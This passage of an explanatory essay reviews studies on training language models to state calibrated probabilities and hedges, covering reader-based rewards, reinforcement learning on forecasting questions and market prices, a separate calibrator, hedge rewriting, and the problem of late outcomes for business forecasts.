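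Reinforcement learning came next. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to give a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Suppose the paragraph is about ratification, which has a true chance of 55%. If the text leads the reader to say 80%, the average reward is −0.85. If it leads the reader to say 55%, the average reward is −0.69. The model may lead the reader to 55% with a percentage, a hedge or a list of alternatives. The model can't exploit the logarithm, because it can't choose which answer the reader will be scored on.

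In tests judged by people and by language models, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. But its text is calibrated only for readers who interpret it much as the simulated reader did in training. If the simulated reader took "likely" to mean 80%, the text would be miscalibrated for a finance director who takes it to mean 60%.

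### Training on real events

The training questions described so far all had known answers. To train a model on forecasts, a developer needs either past events with known outcomes or a substitute for those outcomes. Levy (2025) tried both in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis that appeared as a preprint in June 2026.

Levy trained Qwen2.5 models on settled questions from the platforms Manifold and Metaculus, and gave them old versions of Wikipedia articles to keep out later news. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to single outcomes being too noisy. For example, when a die lands on six, a model that correctly gave that result a one-in-six chance scores worse than one that said 100%.

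To isolate the effect of noisy feedback, Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. Levy trained one version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on the real answers and another on random draws of 0 or 100, with the real answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the first version got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%. A third version, rewarded only for using the right format, got about 67.5%, so at this scale noisy feedback was worse than no feedback on the answers.

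The training algorithm may have contributed to the problem. It has the model answer each question several times, divides each answer's difference from the group's average score by the spread of the scores, and strengthens the answers that scored above average. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model tries two forecasts, 70% and 100%. If the event happens, 100% has the better Brier score by 0.09. If it doesn't, 70% is better by 0.51, so 70% scores better on average. After the division, both gaps count equally and 100% is favoured seven times out of ten, so the score is no longer proper. In a note of October 2026, Levy cites later research in which removing the division improved calibration, and accepts that keeping it weakened the outcome experiments. However, the distortion favours extreme forecasts, so it doesn't explain why the models settled on 50%.

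Market prices worked better as a target. Levy used 512 of the busiest markets on Polymarket, with a short news summary for each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's logarithmic score, where higher is better, rose from −1.66 to −0.42, passing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.62. But the score measures agreement with the market, not with what later happened. Longer summaries also helped Claude more than the small models.

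Training on outcomes can work with more data. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested two models that other teams had trained this way. OpenForecaster-8B learned from about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, along with Metaculus questions, and Future-as-a-label-32B learned from 5,120 questions generated from news.

Dai and colleagues' own method adds a separate calibrator and leaves the forecasting model unchanged. The calibrator, built on a Llama model with only a billion parameters, reads the question and the first forecast and returns a corrected one. They trained it on 7,824 questions, using both the outcomes and human forecasts. The human data were the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and price movements over time on Polymarket. The table gives Brier scores on questions settled after the training data ended. The calibrator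 was not trained on any Kalshi questions.

| Forecaster | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| OpenForecaster-8B (trained from Qwen3-8B) | 0.157 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibrator | 0.137 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B (trained from Qwen3-32B) | 0.137 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-32B with calibrator | 0.133 | 0.228 |

Both trained models improved on the first set. On Kalshi, the larger one did worse than the model it started from, and worse than answering 50% every time. The calibrator helped in all four cases, but it can't supply knowledge a model lacks. The human crowd scored 0.061 on the first set, far better than any of the models.

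Most of the calibrator's benefit came from learning from outcomes. Training on outcomes alone lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.128, and adding human forecasts lowered it to 0.125. Ordinary Platt scaling reached 0.129, so the calibrator added little on familiar platforms. It helped more on Kalshi, where Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's score to 0.251.

The human forecasts are more valuable for measuring confidence in an estimate. The calibrator returns a curve over possible probabilities, and a wider curve indicates less confidence. Forecasting errors tended to be larger when the curve was wider, whereas models' stated confidence in their own forecasts was a poor guide. A memo writer could use the width to decide which forecasts need a warning that they may soon change.

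### Carrying the number into the words

Correcting a model's probability helps readers little if its answer still says "will". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites an answer to match the corrected probability. They began with a list of hedges and had three small language models rate how sure each hedge sounds in various sentences. The system estimates the model's certainty in an answer, corrects the estimate with Platt scaling and finds the five hedges whose ratings are closest to the result. Another model then rewrites the answer using those hedges as a guide.

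They tested the method on five open models, from Mistral 7B to Gemma 4 31B, and three sets of questions. It worked best when certainty was estimated from agreement among 20 sampled answers. With that estimate, it cut the calibration error of the wording by 45–59%, depending on the question set. When the rewriting model was given the corrected probabilities without the list of hedges, its wording matched the probabilities less closely.

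The same three small models judged the rewritten text. One was a version of Mistral 7B, a model that did worse than a constant answer of 50 when converting numbers to words and back. Yeh and colleagues checked the panel against human ratings, but people might read the final answers differently. The questions also had known answers. A firm could in principle feed a corrected forecast from Dai and colleagues' calibrator into this system, but neither team tested the combination.

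### Transfer, accuracy and length

The table compares how the methods did on subjects outside their training data. The two reward rows show averages over six other question sets. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40 on those sets.

| Method | On new subjects | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges matched to consistency (OLMo 2 13B) | Faithfulness of 0.76 and 0.77 | 0.4 to 3.3 points lower after training | A few extra words |
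| Right-or-wrong reward (Qwen2.5-7B) | Calibration error of 0.46 | 53.9% | 142 tokens |
| Calibration reward (Qwen2.5-7B) | Calibration error of 0.21 | 56.2% | 300 tokens |
| Reader-based reward (Llama 2 7B) | Better calibration on science questions and biographies | Similar to versions trained for factual accuracy | Whole paragraphs |
| Rewriting with looked-up hedges (five models) | Calibration error 30–62% lower | Answer meant to stay the same | Added hedges |

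The loss in accuracy from fine-tuning depends on the comparison. Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuned model was 3.0 to 6.6 points less accurate than the original model with a prompt asking it to express uncertainty.

The calibration reward doubles the length of answers mainly because the model analyzes its own uncertainty in writing before stating a number. On the original type of question, skipping that analysis cut the average answer from 249 tokens to 113, close to the right-or-wrong model's 92, and raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, so a user who wants short answers can skip the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

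Jenane and colleagues got a less encouraging result for a squared-gap reward. After training on trivia, their model had a calibration error of 0.33 on school maths, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model when it reasoned first. With their graded target, the error was 0.03. They tested only one new subject and trained only the stated uncertainty, not the answers, which may explain part of the difference from Damani and colleagues. The squared-gap model's stated certainty still separated right from wrong maths answers as well as the graded model's did, but it did not match how often the model was right on maths overall. This kind of error is fairly easy to correct with a sample of questions from the new subject.

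Apart from GPT-3, all the models trained in these studies are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for the leading assistants. It is also unclear whether models that learn to state their certainty honestly on quiz questions will do the same in forecasts.

### Bold rivals, confident prose and late outcomes

A model trained to write "55%" may lose few users to a bolder one, because in the experiments on advice, people marked advisers down for saying "I'm not sure" but not for giving a percentage. The training studies measured calibration and accuracy, not which model people would choose. A developer could test this by randomly giving customers a calibrated or a bolder version and recording whether they return and how good their decisions are.

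Damani and colleagues' results count against a narrower version of the objection, that an honest model will fall behind on leaderboards. Their calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the questions the model was trained for. A model still gets the point if it states low confidence in its best answer and that answer is right, but it gets no point if it refuses to answer.

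A model can also give an honest percentage and still overstate its certainty in the surrounding prose. Damani and colleagues' reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so it would not penalize a memo that gives ratification a 55% chance and then recommends a sales plan that treats it as certain. Band and colleagues, and Yeh and colleagues, tested remedies on questions with known answers, with some success. A memo that combines a percentage with confident prose is a harder case. If a simulated reader simply copied the 55%, the memo would receive the full reward, so this kind of training must use simulated readers that are swayed by the prose as much as people are.

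The hardest problem for a business is that outcomes arrive late. The heat-pump firm's quarterly memos would take decades to yield enough outcomes even to test an assistant, and Dai and colleagues needed far more to train their calibrator. The firm therefore has to use a model or calibrator trained on other people's questions, and the Kalshi results show that such training can make forecasts worse on a new set of questions. Market prices are available before outcomes are known, and Levy's experiment shows that a small model can learn from them, but few people trade on a trade agreement in a mid-sized country and nobody trades on one manufacturer's sales. The firm could collect forecasts from its own staff, but Dai and colleagues' human forecasts came from public platforms with many participants. Training on forecasts from a dozen managers who all want the new plant would make the assistant's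 forecasts as optimistic as theirs.
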